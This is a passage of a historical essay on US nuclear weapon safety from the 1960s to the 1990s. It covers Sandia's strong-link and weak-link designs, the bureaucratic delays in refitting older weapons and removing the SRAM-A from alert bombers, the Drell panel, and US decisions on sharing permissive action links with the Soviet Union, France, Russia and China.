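On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain, killing seven of the eleven men aboard the two aircraft. The high explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs detonated when they hit the ground. Searchers found a third bomb on land and recovered the fourth from the sea on 7 April, after a Sandia team under Randy Maydew calculated where it had probably fallen. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of slightly contaminated soil and vegetation.

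Two years later, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland. The high explosive in its four bombs detonated and spread plutonium over the ice, and the clean-up took four months. SAC had already cut back its airborne alert after Palomares, partly because of the cost. It stopped the flights altogether after Thule, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

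Grounding the armed bombers probably did more for safety in the short run than any new switch could have. The House Armed Services Committee's expert panel report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), found no accident between 1968 and 1990 in which an American weapon had scattered plutonium. But loaded bombers still stood on runways, where they could catch fire.

At Palomares and Thule, fire or impact set off the high explosive directly, causing contamination that no arming switch could have prevented. Chemists later developed an insensitive high explosive that is very hard to set off in this way. It contains about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the conventional kind, so a warhead using it must be larger and heavier for the same yield.

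### Walske's limits

Meanwhile Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, was worried about the wording of the Pentagon's safety requirements. A typical requirement set the chance of a premature nuclear detonation at no more than one in a million but did not make clear what period or event this covered. If it applied once to every weapon, and the country had about 10,000 of them, the chance that one would go off was roughly

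10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100

Stevens writes that no one in authority could have accepted such a figure politically. Sandia's designers had instead meant one in a million for each weapon in each accident. Walske discussed the problem with Del Olson and three other Sandia engineers, and on 14 March 1968 he sent the AEC new standard wording.

The chance of a premature detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per weapon in each accident. Both limits apply before a missile's launch or, for a bomb, before the signal that begins to arm it. Walske defined normal conditions as those a weapon must survive in full working order. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, the weapon need not work properly afterwards, but it must not go off.

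For 10,000 weapons, the limit for normal conditions allows a combined chance of

10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/100,000

over the lifetimes of all of them. The National Security Archive's 2014 account describes the standard as an annual risk, but Walske's text, which the House Armed Services Committee reprinted, does not mention a year. The difference is considerable for a weapon that stays in service for decades.

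The total risk depends partly on how many accidents happen, so the limit for accidents does not cap it. Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule involved ten bombs. If each bomb had just met the limit, the chance of a nuclear explosion in at least one of them would have been about one in 100,000. That is about the same risk that the standard allowed for 10,000 weapons combined over a lifetime of normal service.

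Walske told the AEC that he understood the new limits would not make weapons slower or more expensive to develop. He based this on informal talks with AEC and laboratory staff, who did not yet have a design that could meet the limits.

### A bargain at Sandia

Bob Peurifoy had put sensing switches into the W49 warhead in 1958. In essays he exchanged with Carl Carlson in 1966 and 1967, he proposed safety devices that would respond only to a unique signal instead of a plain 28 volts. Tom Brumleve, at Sandia's California branch, pressed for reform at about the same time in a memorandum titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". He pointed out that Sandia had far more people assessing whether weapons would work than whether they were safe. Management recalled the memo and kept one copy on file. Stevens thought the memo was unfair and feared that Sandia's rivals would use it, but he admits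 that it provoked a useful debate.

In July 1968 Sandia created a nuclear safety department and put Stevens in charge. As Stevens remembers it, vice president Jack Howard gave him about half a dozen engineers and two years to find a way to make weapons safer by orders of magnitude. If they failed, the group would disband. Stan Spray, who led the engineers, had earlier worked on the B57 bomb, where bent pins in electrical connectors had caused a lot of trouble. His first recruits were Alan Fine, Jack Hickman, Jim McClure, Glenn Norris, Jay Grear and Dick Worrell.

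One early project, Crescent, explored a bomb that could survive almost any accident. Its designers hoped to prevent the scattering of plutonium with a strong, insulated case, but the case would have made the bomb several inches wider, and Stevens doubted that the Air Force would want it. The project's electrical work was more useful, producing a safety switch that moved only when it received a series of pulses, and equipment for the aircraft to send them.

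Spray's group also tried to use a computer program to list every way an electrical system could fail dangerously. To avoid secrecy rules, they tested the program on the wiring of an imaginary electric stove, whose switches worked somewhat like those in an early weapon. Even the stove had far too many possible failures to examine one by one.

Experiments with burned components were more alarming. Engineers normally sealed circuit boards in plastic to protect and insulate them. Sandia's materials specialists found that these plastics charred when heated and began to conduct electricity, so a fire could connect circuits that a wiring diagram showed as separate. In one test, a heavy current left char and splattered metal across a board from the W72, a warhead that Sandia had just finished developing. About five had come off the production line, and Sandia had them recalled and added fuses.

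### Strong links and weak links

The group therefore stopped trying to work out everything a weapon might do in a fire. They looked for a few parts whose behavior they could predict, and arranged them so that safety did not depend on the other parts. Stevens dates the idea to mid-1969 and says the group described it to the Pentagon in 1970. The House Armed Services Committee dates the finished system to 1972 and its first use, in the B61-5 bomb, to 1977.

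Engineers start by putting a barrier around the parts that can fire the detonators. They call the space inside the exclusion region, because the barrier excludes stray electricity. As long as the barrier holds, wires outside it can melt together and batteries can discharge in any order without firing the weapon.

The weapon still has to work when the President orders its use, so power needs a path into it. Engineers control that path with two strong links, switches that are normally open and tough enough to stay open in an accident. One closes when it receives a specific signal that a human operator starts. The other closes when it senses the motion of the weapon actually being delivered, much like the sensing devices of the 1950s.

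A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any switch or barrier. The design therefore includes a weak link, a part that the weapon cannot fire without and that heat ruins early. Engineers put it in the same surroundings as the strong links so that a fire heats them together. By the time the strong links fail, the weak link has already failed and the weapon can no longer fire. Engineers have to show that the weak link always fails first, which they can test by heating the parts, but they do not have to know how hot a fire will be or how long it will burn.

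The unique signal deals with the fault that Souder found. A 28-volt supply runs through much of an aircraft, so a single bad connection can send 28 volts to the wrong place. A long, irregular pattern of pulses is much harder to produce by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the pattern has 20 pulses and that each can be one of two kinds. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible patterns, so a random one has slightly less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

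But stray electricity can also form a regular pattern. A loose, vibrating wire might produce the same pulse over and over, so even a long signal would be a poor choice if its pattern were regular. The equipment must also not hold the whole pattern ready to send, or one short circuit could release it.

### When two links fail together

The numbers in Walske's letter suggest why engineers wanted two strong links. Suppose that each link fails dangerously in one accident out of 1,000. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, multiplying the chances gives one in a million, which just meets the limit. But one event, such as an unusually violent impact, might defeat both links. Suppose that this accounts for one percent of each link's failures. The chance of a shared failure is then

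0.01 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

The links could also fail separately in the same accident, which adds slightly less than one in a million to the probability. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the limit, even though 99 percent of failures are independent.

Making each link more reliable helps less when some failures affect both. If each link failed only once in 10,000 accidents, two fully independent links would fail together once in 100 million. If one percent of failures were shared, both would fail in about one accident in a million, still very slightly over the limit. A tenfold improvement in both links would then make the weapon only about eleven times safer, instead of a hundred times. Looking for causes that could defeat both links may be more worthwhile.

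Having one strong link respond to a signal and the other to motion helps keep them independent, because a stray current that happened to imitate the signal would not also close the link that senses motion. But an accident can still undermine that independence. At Goldsboro, the first bomb fell from an aircraft under an open parachute, so a link that sensed motion might well have closed, and the weapon's safety would have depended on the unique signal alone. On the B61-5 bombs carried by F-4 fighters, the Air Force had bypassed the strong link that needed the signal, so only the one that sensed motion was left.

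### Can anyone demonstrate one in a million?

Officials were confident about safety long before they had much evidence. In August 1958, an officer told Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation of a sealed-pit weapon with proper controls "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive. In a 1959 report, Carlson estimated the risk of a spontaneous detonation, excluding human error, at one in 100 million. Two years later, a single switch kept a bomb from exploding at Goldsboro.

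There has never been an accidental nuclear explosion, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of the ten bombs in the accidents at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule had had a one-in-four chance of producing a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 6 percent chance that none did.

Engineers can use tests to support claims about single parts. If about 3,000 strong links went through simulated accidents without a dangerous failure, engineers could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. These tests would be expensive because they would wreck the links. It is much harder to test for a shared failure, in which one event defeats both links, if it happens only once in 100,000 accidents. On average, engineers would have to test and wreck 100,000 pairs of links together to see it once, and they would see it only if their simulated accidents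 included the event that caused it.

The alternative was to combine estimates for each part into a tiny overall probability. Stevens distrusted this method, as he did for one-point safety. His colleagues had to review analyses in which contractors claimed risks of less than one in a billion, with no record of real failures to support them. In about 1970, he and Don Gregson, his counterpart in California, agreed to leave probabilities out of their safety analyses. Stevens wanted to lay the hardware on a table, state how it would behave in an accident, and invite skeptics to prove him wrong.

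This was a sensible way to treat Walske's limits, because nobody could measure a probability of one in a million, but the figure was strict enough to rule out a weapon that depended on a single 28-volt switch. Spray's design replaced much of the guesswork with claims that engineers could test, such as which of two parts fails first in a fire. It could not rule out an accident that nobody had thought to simulate. In his history of the program, published by the National Security Archive, Stevens wrote that the public should understand that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

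The older weapons were harder to judge because they had no such arrangement of links. Brodie's review describes a mid-1970s study that could not calculate how unsafe a given weapon was. The House Armed Services Committee's panel thought that meeting the limits required good data, careful analysis of possible failures and "a certain amount of good judgment". It also wanted anyone who claimed that a weapon was safe to have to prove it, so that officials could not keep a weapon in service merely because nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

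## Why did refitting the older weapons take so long?

By 1972 Sandia had strong and weak links that could keep a fire or crash from setting off a bomb, but thousands of weapons already in service lacked them. From 1974 a small group of Sandia engineers tried to have the most exposed of these weapons refitted, retired, or at least taken off alert aircraft. It took them sixteen years to get the last unimproved weapons off alert bombers.

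### The Fowler letter

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had reviewed the stockpile in light of Stan Spray's fire tests and concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft needed attention first. He proposed refitting four older types of bomb. Glenn Fowler, the vice president he reported to, agreed.

When Sandia's other senior managers heard the proposal on 1 February 1974, Stevens writes, their reactions ranged from indifference to direct opposition. Vice presidents Tom Cook and Al Narath argued that a refit would suggest Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. Their view prevailed, so Sandia itself was the first to reject the proposal.

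In April, Fowler and Peurifoy took the proposal to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the AEC's military division, but got no commitment from him. They decided to put their concerns on record. Charlie Burks, who managed the B61 program, drafted a letter, and Fowler sent it to Graves on 15 November 1974.

Fowler recommended a ten-year program to retire or refit seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four others with new designs. Until then, he wanted the AEC to warn the Secretary of Defense about the danger of keeping these weapons on quick reaction alert, and to recommend limiting such alerts to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". Limiting alerts would have been the quickest way to reduce the risk, since crews can unload a bomber far faster than a factory can rebuild a bomb, but it was also the hardest measure for the Air Force to accept.

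The letter shocked Don Cotter, who had promoted the first coded locks at Sandia and now chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee. Cotter and Graves came to Sandia to see Spray's collection of burned and crushed weapon parts, and reacted angrily. Spray's presentation became known as the "Burned Board Briefing", and by 1990 Sandia had given it to about 5,000 people.

### From studies to a program

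Stevens describes the official response as mostly delay, disguised as a demand for detailed studies. But he admired the main study, a joint review of the whole stockpile that Cotter's committee approved in May 1975. Each armed service formed a technical group, as did the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the AEC's weapons work. Spray and Jay Grear gave the groups a common method for rating how safely each weapon's hardware would respond to an accident, and then considering how severe and how likely that accident was. Officials could then compare dangers as different as a lightning strike during maintenance and a fuel fire under an aircraft.

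The Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a separate study from 1975 to 1977 that concentrated on use control and left nuclear detonation safety to the other review. They did not give Sandia the results, although they had invited one of its engineers to work on the study full time.

In the fall of 1977, Richard Brodie, a retired Air Force colonel who had joined Sandia, turned the joint review into a schedule. He worked out which weapons to retire, refit or replace without exceeding the capacity of the existing factories. The new Department of Energy sent the plan to the Pentagon in September 1978.

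The Pentagon endorsed the goal the following March but preferred replacing weapons to refitting them. It would consider refits only if they did not interfere with producing new weapons. It accepted two of the proposed refits, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and excluded seventeen. In the end, only three refits went ahead. In April 1980 Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, told Congress that the budget did not include the money requested for the program.

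In its 1990 report, the House Armed Services Committee's panel quoted an earlier presidential task group that found it "distressing" that modifications began only in 1984. The laboratories had identified the technical means in 1973.

The way the government paid for warheads probably encouraged the preference for new ones. The Department of Energy bore the cost, so the armed services got them free and had little reason to choose a cheap refit over a new weapon with better performance. In a tribute published by Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), Peurifoy blamed the Pentagon's "free goods" attitude. He had helped write a 1976 study that recommended leaving warhead costs with the civilian agency, and later called this a mistake.

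The B53, a large bomb from the early 1960s, shows that a refit could move quickly when the Air Force wanted the weapon. According to The Nuclear Information Project, the government brought it back into service in 1987 to threaten deeply buried targets. *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), an annual report to the President from the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy, records that development of a refit began that February and that crews finished installing it twenty months later, in October 1988. The refit added only one strong link, so the bomb still fell short of the modern standard.

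Across the stockpile, progress was much slower. By about 1990, thirteen years after the first bomb with modern electrical safety, 52 percent of weapons had it. That is an average gain of

52 / 13 = 4 percentage points a year,

which would have left the last weapons without it until about 2002. Insensitive high explosive, introduced in 1979, had reached only 25 percent. At that rate, the whole stockpile would not have had it until about 2023.

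### The F-4 dispute

Even a new bomb might not get the full benefit of its safety features, as the dispute over the B61-5 of 1977 showed. The F-4 could not send the signal for one of the bomb's two strong links. The Air Force's requirements had allowed for this, and Sandia had provided a selector on the outside of the case to bypass the link. Under the proposed safety rules, crews would bypass the link when they loaded the bomb and leave it bypassed throughout the alert.

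Sandia objected on 23 December 1977. In the previous four years, electrical faults in F-4s had sent stray voltages toward weapons at least five times, once operating a safety component in a bomb. The link would have protected against this kind of fault.

Officials at the Department of Energy's headquarters took offense and told Sandia to send future comments through the department's Albuquerque office. That office had already approved interim rules without consulting Sandia. Jack Howard, Sandia's executive vice president, protested strongly. In a draft, he warned that safety rules might end up without civilian signatures, which he called "unfortunate if not illegal". Stevens persuaded him to soften the wording.

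A review team then visited a NATO air base in West Germany and recommended approving the rules. Its Sandia member was Leon Smith, who had demonstrated the first coded locks with Cotter. Smith thought the crews could still take off in time if they bypassed the link at the last opportunity. Both links would then have protected the bomb for almost all its time on the ground.

This was a good compromise, because it met the Air Force's stated need for speed and left the bomb exposed only briefly. But the F-4 would soon lose its nuclear mission, which Stevens says contributed to the decision not to take the disagreement higher. According to the annual report to the President, the two departments later agreed that all nuclear-capable tactical aircraft would be able to send the signal by 2000, twenty-three years after the first bomb that needed it.

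### The missile on the alert bombers

The longest dispute was over the Short-Range Attack Missile, or SRAM-A, which bombers began carrying in 1972. The War Zone's *The Time When A Burning B-52 Nearly Caused A Nuclear Catastrophe* explains that crews would have fired these missiles at Soviet air defenses on the way to their main targets. Each carried a W69 warhead with an estimated yield of 170 to 200 kilotons.

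The House panel warned that a bomber might catch fire while its crew practiced starting the engines, or that another aircraft might crash into it while taking off or landing. Either accident could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion.

In September 1980 a B-52 on ground alert with nuclear weapons aboard caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but none of the weapons detonated. Major General Howard Leaf, the Air Force's inspector general, had already heard Sandia's briefing, and he took up the matter again in January 1981. His interest led to better firefighting at bomber bases and changes to the engine-start drills.

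Leaf also asked Harold Smith, an Air Force consultant, to check Sandia's claim that nobody could predict how the older weapons would behave in a fire. Smith thought the behavior was largely predictable. He expected damaged circuits to short out and disable the weapon, which would make fire a reliability problem instead of a safety problem. Stevens called this "incredibly naive", and Spray's experiments with charred circuit boards support Stevens. But Smith's opinion gave the Air Force a technical argument that the risk was low.

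By the end of 1988, the SRAM-A was the only weapon on alert bombers without some improved protection against an accidental detonation. The Pentagon planned to replace it with a new missile, the SRAM II, between 1993 and 1998, so the old missiles could have stayed on alert for up to ten more years.

In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of the Department of Energy's weapons programs. He invited Wade to bring the Nuclear Weapons Council, a new joint body of the Energy and Defense departments, to Sandia for a briefing. Wade did not reply. The next month Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the issue with the Energy Department's under secretary, who agreed that it was serious and referred him to Wade. Wade then exchanged letters with Robert Barker, his counterpart at the Pentagon, in what Stevens calls "evasive actions".

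A review panel led by Gordon Moe, a defense consultant, concluded in July 1988 that "attention to safety has waned". In their annual report for that year, the two departments told the President that the missile's safety was of "great interest and concern" to both, but wrote in the summary that they had no significant disagreements about safety. Stevens recalls that junior officers in both departments resisted mentioning the missile at all.

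The engineers got past these officials partly by luck. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn, who was in New Mexico campaigning for a colleague, visited Sandia, where Peurifoy briefed him. Glenn asked whether the new Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, knew about the problem, and offered to raise it on a trip they would soon take together. The department then hired Moe to brief Watkins and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. Moe insisted that Peurifoy attend, but Peurifoy's superior at first refused to pay for the trip. Narath, who had opposed the refits in 1974 and was now Sandia's president, wanted Peurifoy at a staff meeting instead, but eventually let him make the trip.

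That fall the government created a weapon safety committee and began a special study of the missile. Barker required numerical estimates of the risk, although Sandia had long argued that the hardware was too unpredictable for such estimates to mean much.

### Two weeks in 1990

On 23 May 1990 the directors of all three weapons laboratories told a Senate subcommittee that the missiles should come off the alert bombers. *Nuclear Lab Chiefs Urge Grounding of Missile* (1990), a Washington Post story reprinted in the Roanoke Times, described the testimony as impromptu. The testimony appeared to surprise both departments. Senator James Exon, the subcommittee's chairman, thought "any reasonable person" would want changes, the Roanoke Times reported. The Washington Post also reported that the Pentagon had decided to leave the missiles on alert.

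Early in June, about two weeks after the hearing, Cheney ordered the missiles off the alert bombers. The special study, finished in July, confirmed that the missiles were not safe enough. Cheney made the order permanent in December.

The timing suggests that Congress and the press forced the decision. Cheney had received Moe's briefing months earlier but acted only after the public testimony, and he did not wait for the study. The end of the Cold War made the order easier to give, because a surprise Soviet attack seemed much less likely. But the end of the Cold War was not enough by itself, since the Pentagon still wanted the missiles on alert in the spring of 1990, months after the Berlin Wall fell.

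Stevens calls the idea that the laboratory directors settled the matter "nonsensical" and writes that the senators' questions caught them unprepared. He credits Peurifoy and Moe. Their work certainly let the directors answer as they did. Without the sixteen years of briefings and memoranda, a reporter would have had little to publish and Congress little to ask about. But the memoranda had not persuaded the Pentagon while the argument stayed within the government.

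In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert and canceled the SRAM II, the planned replacement that had justified keeping the old missile in service.

### The Drell panel

In June 1990 the House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, asked three physicists to independently review the whole stockpile. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel. The other members were Charles Townes of Berkeley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, and John Foster, who had started Livermore's research on coded locks in the 1950s. The committees asked how to strengthen the process for assuring safety, whether designers applied the right criteria, and whether existing and planned weapons met those criteria. The panel reported in December but put its answers about individual weapons in a classified section.

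The panel found that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade. New three-dimensional computer calculations had shown that some warheads were more likely to explode accidentally than designers had believed. The panel contrasted the government's slowness over other weapons with its quick modification of some nuclear artillery shells in response to a safety concern.

The panel thought the existing safety groups had a conflict of interest, because the service that wanted a weapon always chaired the group reviewing it and supplied most of its members. The panel proposed independent "Red Teams" to look for dangers in each weapon's design and handling, with direct access to the two secretaries if a dispute could not be settled. It also wanted the Department of Energy's representative to chair the Nuclear Weapons Council on safety matters.

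The panel recommended modern electrical safety throughout the stockpile, and insensitive high explosive and fire-resistant pits in every weapon carried by aircraft. Fire-resistant pits can contain molten plutonium during a fuel fire. An impact at about 100 miles an hour can detonate conventional high explosive, while the insensitive kind needs at least 1,200. The panel saw no technical reason to delay these changes.

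### The Trident warhead

The extra weight of insensitive explosive mattered most on missiles. In 1983, when the government chose the W88 warhead for the Navy's new Trident II, using this explosive would have required one of three sacrifices:

- a modest reduction in the yield of each warhead;
- perhaps 10 percent less range with a full load;
- seven warheads on each missile instead of eight.

The government chose conventional explosive because the Navy wanted the full range with eight warheads. Officials also judged that the alternative offered no significant safety advantage, because submarines and their bases were isolated from the public.

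The missile's layout added to the danger. To fit three rocket stages into a submarine's launch tube, designers arranged the warheads in a ring around the third-stage motor, whose propellant could detonate. If it detonated while a crew was loading the missile, fragments could hit a warhead from the side at several points. One-point safety does not cover such an accident. Using a less dangerous propellant in that stage would have reduced the maximum range by less than 4 percent.

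The isolation argument was reasonable for a submarine on patrol but weaker for one in port, where the Navy loaded missiles with their warheads already attached. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported a conclusion that an accident at either Trident base could devastate nearby towns. Cheney replied that the W88 was safe "when properly and safely deployed". The panel pointed out that attaching the warheads after the missile was in its tube would eliminate the loading danger.

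The panel asked for a policy review that would weigh the risks against the cost of a redesign, but it did not recommend halting the Trident program. It noted that arms control might soon reduce the number of warheads on each missile. With a lighter load, a safer version could fly even farther than the existing one. Three years later, Stanford researchers studied the options in *Nuclear Weapons Safety and Trident* and warned that secrecy kept their conclusions from being definitive. The United States had also stopped nuclear testing by then, according to the Stanford University News Service, and replacing the warhead would probably have required a few tests, as Kidder had argued.

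The government never made the change. In a 1995 brief, the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, reported that the Air Force, the Navy and the two departments did not think safety justified replacing any warhead. Retirements and new handling procedures had resolved most of the panel's concerns. Drell no longer favored redesigning the nuclear components, because it would probably harm reliability, arms control and nonproliferation.

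### The stockpile today

Retiring older weapons achieved much of what the refit program had failed to do. In his 1991 report, Kidder expected every warhead in the smaller future stockpile to have modern electrical safety, and only the Minuteman and Trident warheads to still lack insensitive explosive.

The Air Force has since moved the W87 warhead to some of its Minuteman III missiles. Sandia National Laboratories reported in about 2005 that this would give the missile the safety features the Drell panel had outlined. The Navy has been slower. In 2020 the Heritage Foundation described a plan for a new warhead, the W93, to replace one of the two types on the Trident II.

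According to the U.S. Department of Defense's 2020 handbook, every weapon then in the stockpile was designed and built in the 1970s and 1980s. Since a new warhead usually takes more than a decade to develop, the division Kidder described has very probably lasted into 2026. If so, bombs and air-launched cruise missiles have both modern electrical safety and insensitive explosive, while Trident warheads have only modern electrical safety.

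## With which countries did the United States share this technology?

The locks and safety switches on American weapons could not prevent an accident or mutiny in another country's nuclear force, which might draw the United States into a war. From 1962 on, American officials therefore considered helping other nuclear powers, including enemies, control their weapons. They gave some help to the Soviet Union, France and post-Soviet Russia, but refused to share PALs with China or Pakistan.

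An unauthorized launch does as much damage as an ordered one, and the victim may not be able to tell the difference before striking back. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, considers articles by Dan Caldwell in 1987 and Gregory Giles in 1993 the best arguments for sharing the locks. One objection is that sharing them would reward governments for building bombs against American wishes. Another is that it might encourage those governments to take more risks. Locks made it easier for American commanders to scatter their weapons in a crisis, and another government that trusted its locks might do the same, or keep more weapons assembled and on alert.

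Secrecy is a further problem, because engineers can hardly fit a lock inside a warhead without discussing how the warhead arms. The United States and the recipient would each learn something about the other's weapons. How much they learned would depend on what they shared. The idea that a coded switch can interrupt an arming circuit gives away very little, but drawings or a finished device could give away a great deal.

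### A speech for Moscow to hear

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, spoke publicly about American measures against accidental and unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, including the new locks. He wanted the Soviet government to hear about these measures and consider adopting similar ones. The United States had barely begun to install the locks, since Kennedy had signed the order for them only six months earlier.

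A speech was more practical than an agreement because McNaughton did not have to disclose classified designs and Soviet officials did not have to admit that they needed help. Americans raised the subject again with Soviet counterparts in 1963. How much detail they gave is unclear, but they probably did not need to give much. The first PALs were simple switches, and engineers who had built hydrogen bombs could have designed their own from a general description.

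There is fairly good evidence that the Soviet Union later had such locks. In 1971 the American and Soviet governments agreed to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use. That was only a promise, but after the Cold War, Western specialists who had talked to former Soviet officers described coded blocking devices on Soviet missiles, whose codes the General Staff in Moscow controlled.

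It is much harder to show that the Soviets got the idea from the Americans. Soviet leaders had their own strong reasons to keep nuclear weapons under central control, and their engineers could have thought of a coded switch independently, as Wilkes did at Sandia. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which uses the case in an argument about AI policy, calls what happened "cooperation". That word seems too strong for the early 1960s, when the Americans mostly described what they were doing and hoped the Soviets would copy it.

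### France and "negative guidance"

Although France was an ally, for most of the 1960s the United States gave it less encouragement than it had given the Soviet Union. The Kennedy administration opposed helping the French nuclear program, and President Lyndon Johnson made this formal policy in April 1964. Relations worsened in 1966, when President Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military structure.

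President Richard Nixon secretly reversed the policy. Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, revealed this in 1989 after interviewing more than 100 former officials. According to Ullman's account, which Burr summarizes in *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*, the program to help France began in 1973 and covered missiles, weapons technology and weapon safety. Declassified documents confirm most of this but give an earlier date. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, Nixon made the basic decision in February 1970, after President Georges Pompidou visited Washington.

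Officials argued fiercely over whether to help France with missiles. John Foster, who had started Livermore's research on coded locks and now ran research and engineering at the Pentagon, went to Paris in June 1970 to find out what the French wanted. Gerard Smith, who directed the government's arms control agency, was on Foster's return flight and afterwards wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, urging him not to help the French. Smith feared that doing so would harm arms talks with Moscow and relations with West Germany.

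Help with safety was much less contentious. The French had broken off talks on the subject in the 1960s and asked to revive them in 1970. American officials were receptive partly because they expected to learn more about the French arsenal. Kissinger told Nixon that limited help would be a "political gesture to Paris" without a major change in policy toward other countries.

Before the talks could start, officials had to win over the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had pressed for PALs a decade earlier. Instructions issued in November 1971 barred American negotiators from disclosing weapon designs or a second category of secrets, which included information on safety and storage. This second restriction made it difficult to discuss safety. The negotiators could explain the principles of PALs but not the details, although a loophole may have allowed them to share some details in the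 second category. The talks began in June 1972, and State Department officials came away thinking that the French took a cautious view of safety.

The better-known method of advising France, "negative guidance", concerned the design of warheads. French scientists would describe what they planned to do, and the Americans would tell them when they were going wrong. In the summer of 1973 Robert Galley, the French defense minister, asked for this kind of help with the trigger of a new warhead. Kissinger believed this did not need Congress's consent, because the Americans would not hand over any of their designs. Galley agreed that "choosing between two ways of triggering doesn't need Congressional approval."

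This was a thin distinction, because when a designer has only a few options, ruling out the bad ones more or less reveals the good one. Even one of Kissinger's own aides, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, told French officials in 1975 that the Atomic Energy Act stood in the way of such indirect advice. The documents released so far do not show when, or whether, the White House approved it. Ullman's sources thought the collaboration was probably closest under President Jimmy Carter, but they admitted that nobody really knew what the engineers told each other "over lunch and dinner".

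Ullman argued that the arrangement had "almost certainly" broken American law. The administration of George H. W. Bush confirmed the cooperation but rejected the charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. The administration cited a 1961 agreement on exchanging some classified information with France. The two governments suspended that agreement in 1966, resumed it in 1972 and amended it in 1985 to cover the "safety, security and reliability" of nuclear activities, which suggests that the earlier text had not clearly covered these subjects. WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* says that Washington may have violated the spirit of the law and at times the letter. The French Defense Ministry also confirmed the help but insisted that France's deterrent remained totally independent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989).

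The negotiators' instructions for the safety talks were well within the law, at least on paper. France probably learned little more about locks than McNaughton had said publicly in 1962.

Kissinger's main interest was diplomatic. He wanted to keep the French hopeful without giving them much, and thought he could use their rivalry with Britain to keep Western Europe from uniting against the United States. The pace of American help therefore depended on Franco-American relations. When the two governments quarreled over the Middle East war of October 1973, Galley's newest requests made no progress, although the safety talks continued.

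### Russia's laboratories

After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Americans worried that the new Russian government might lose control of its weapons, nuclear material or weapons scientists. Congress paid for a large program, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help secure them. The two countries' weapons laboratories also began working together directly. Their scientists had already met at each other's test sites in 1988 for an experiment in measuring nuclear explosions.

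In December 1994 the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement. It let specialists share unclassified technical information about keeping warheads safe and secure, and it ran until 2007. This was much closer cooperation than the contacts of 1963, because engineers could now work on a problem together for years. They still could not exchange classified designs, so the agreement did not allow Sandia to hand over a modern PAL.

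Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, helped start this cooperation. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, an account of his later work with China, Hecker (2026) explains that the laboratories set out to help the Russian institutes manage enormous security risks. He writes that Americans and Russians worked together as peers, and that joint work in basic science opened the way to more sensitive subjects. The objection about secrets was also weaker here, because the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and its designers had less to learn from an unguarded remark than the French or Chinese did.

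### China asks for help

Harold Agnew, who had proposed coded locks to the Joint Committee after its tour of Europe, also brought China's request for them to Washington. At a banquet there in January 1979, Wang Ganchang, the physicist who had led the experimental work on China's first atomic bomb, asked Agnew about his interests. Agnew did not know who Wang was and answered "defense science".

The conversation led to invitations to China. In 1982 Agnew became the first Westerner to visit the nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He had left Los Alamos by then and went as a private citizen. His hosts asked for American help with PALs, and he passed on the request when he came home. Officials at the Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

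The treaty was a doubtful reason. Article I forbids the United States from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". It also forbids helping other countries make or acquire nuclear weapons, but only countries that had not exploded one before 1967. China exploded its first in 1964. Unless a lock counts as part of a weapon, the treaty does not clearly rule out helping China with locks. American secrecy law was a more serious obstacle, as it had been with France.

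In the early 1990s, the United States again refused to share the locks with China. According to a 2007 New York Times report that Lewis quotes, the Clinton administration feared that sharing them would teach China too much about American weapons. Hecker does not mention a new request for PALs in those years, but he describes a broader effort to cooperate on weapon safety.

In February 1994 General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in China's weapons program, visited the three American weapons laboratories with several colleagues. Hecker went to China in March and again in October. Between those trips, he and his colleagues at Los Alamos wrote a paper for the Department of Energy that reviewed their past contacts with Chinese scientists, argued for cooperation, and assessed China's arsenal. They concluded that China had built its weapons mainly for reliability and kept them safe through careful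 handling. The weapons apparently lacked both one-point-safe designs and insensitive high explosive. Hecker and his colleagues also thought that Russia might by then have helped China with PALs, which suggests they assumed Russia had them.

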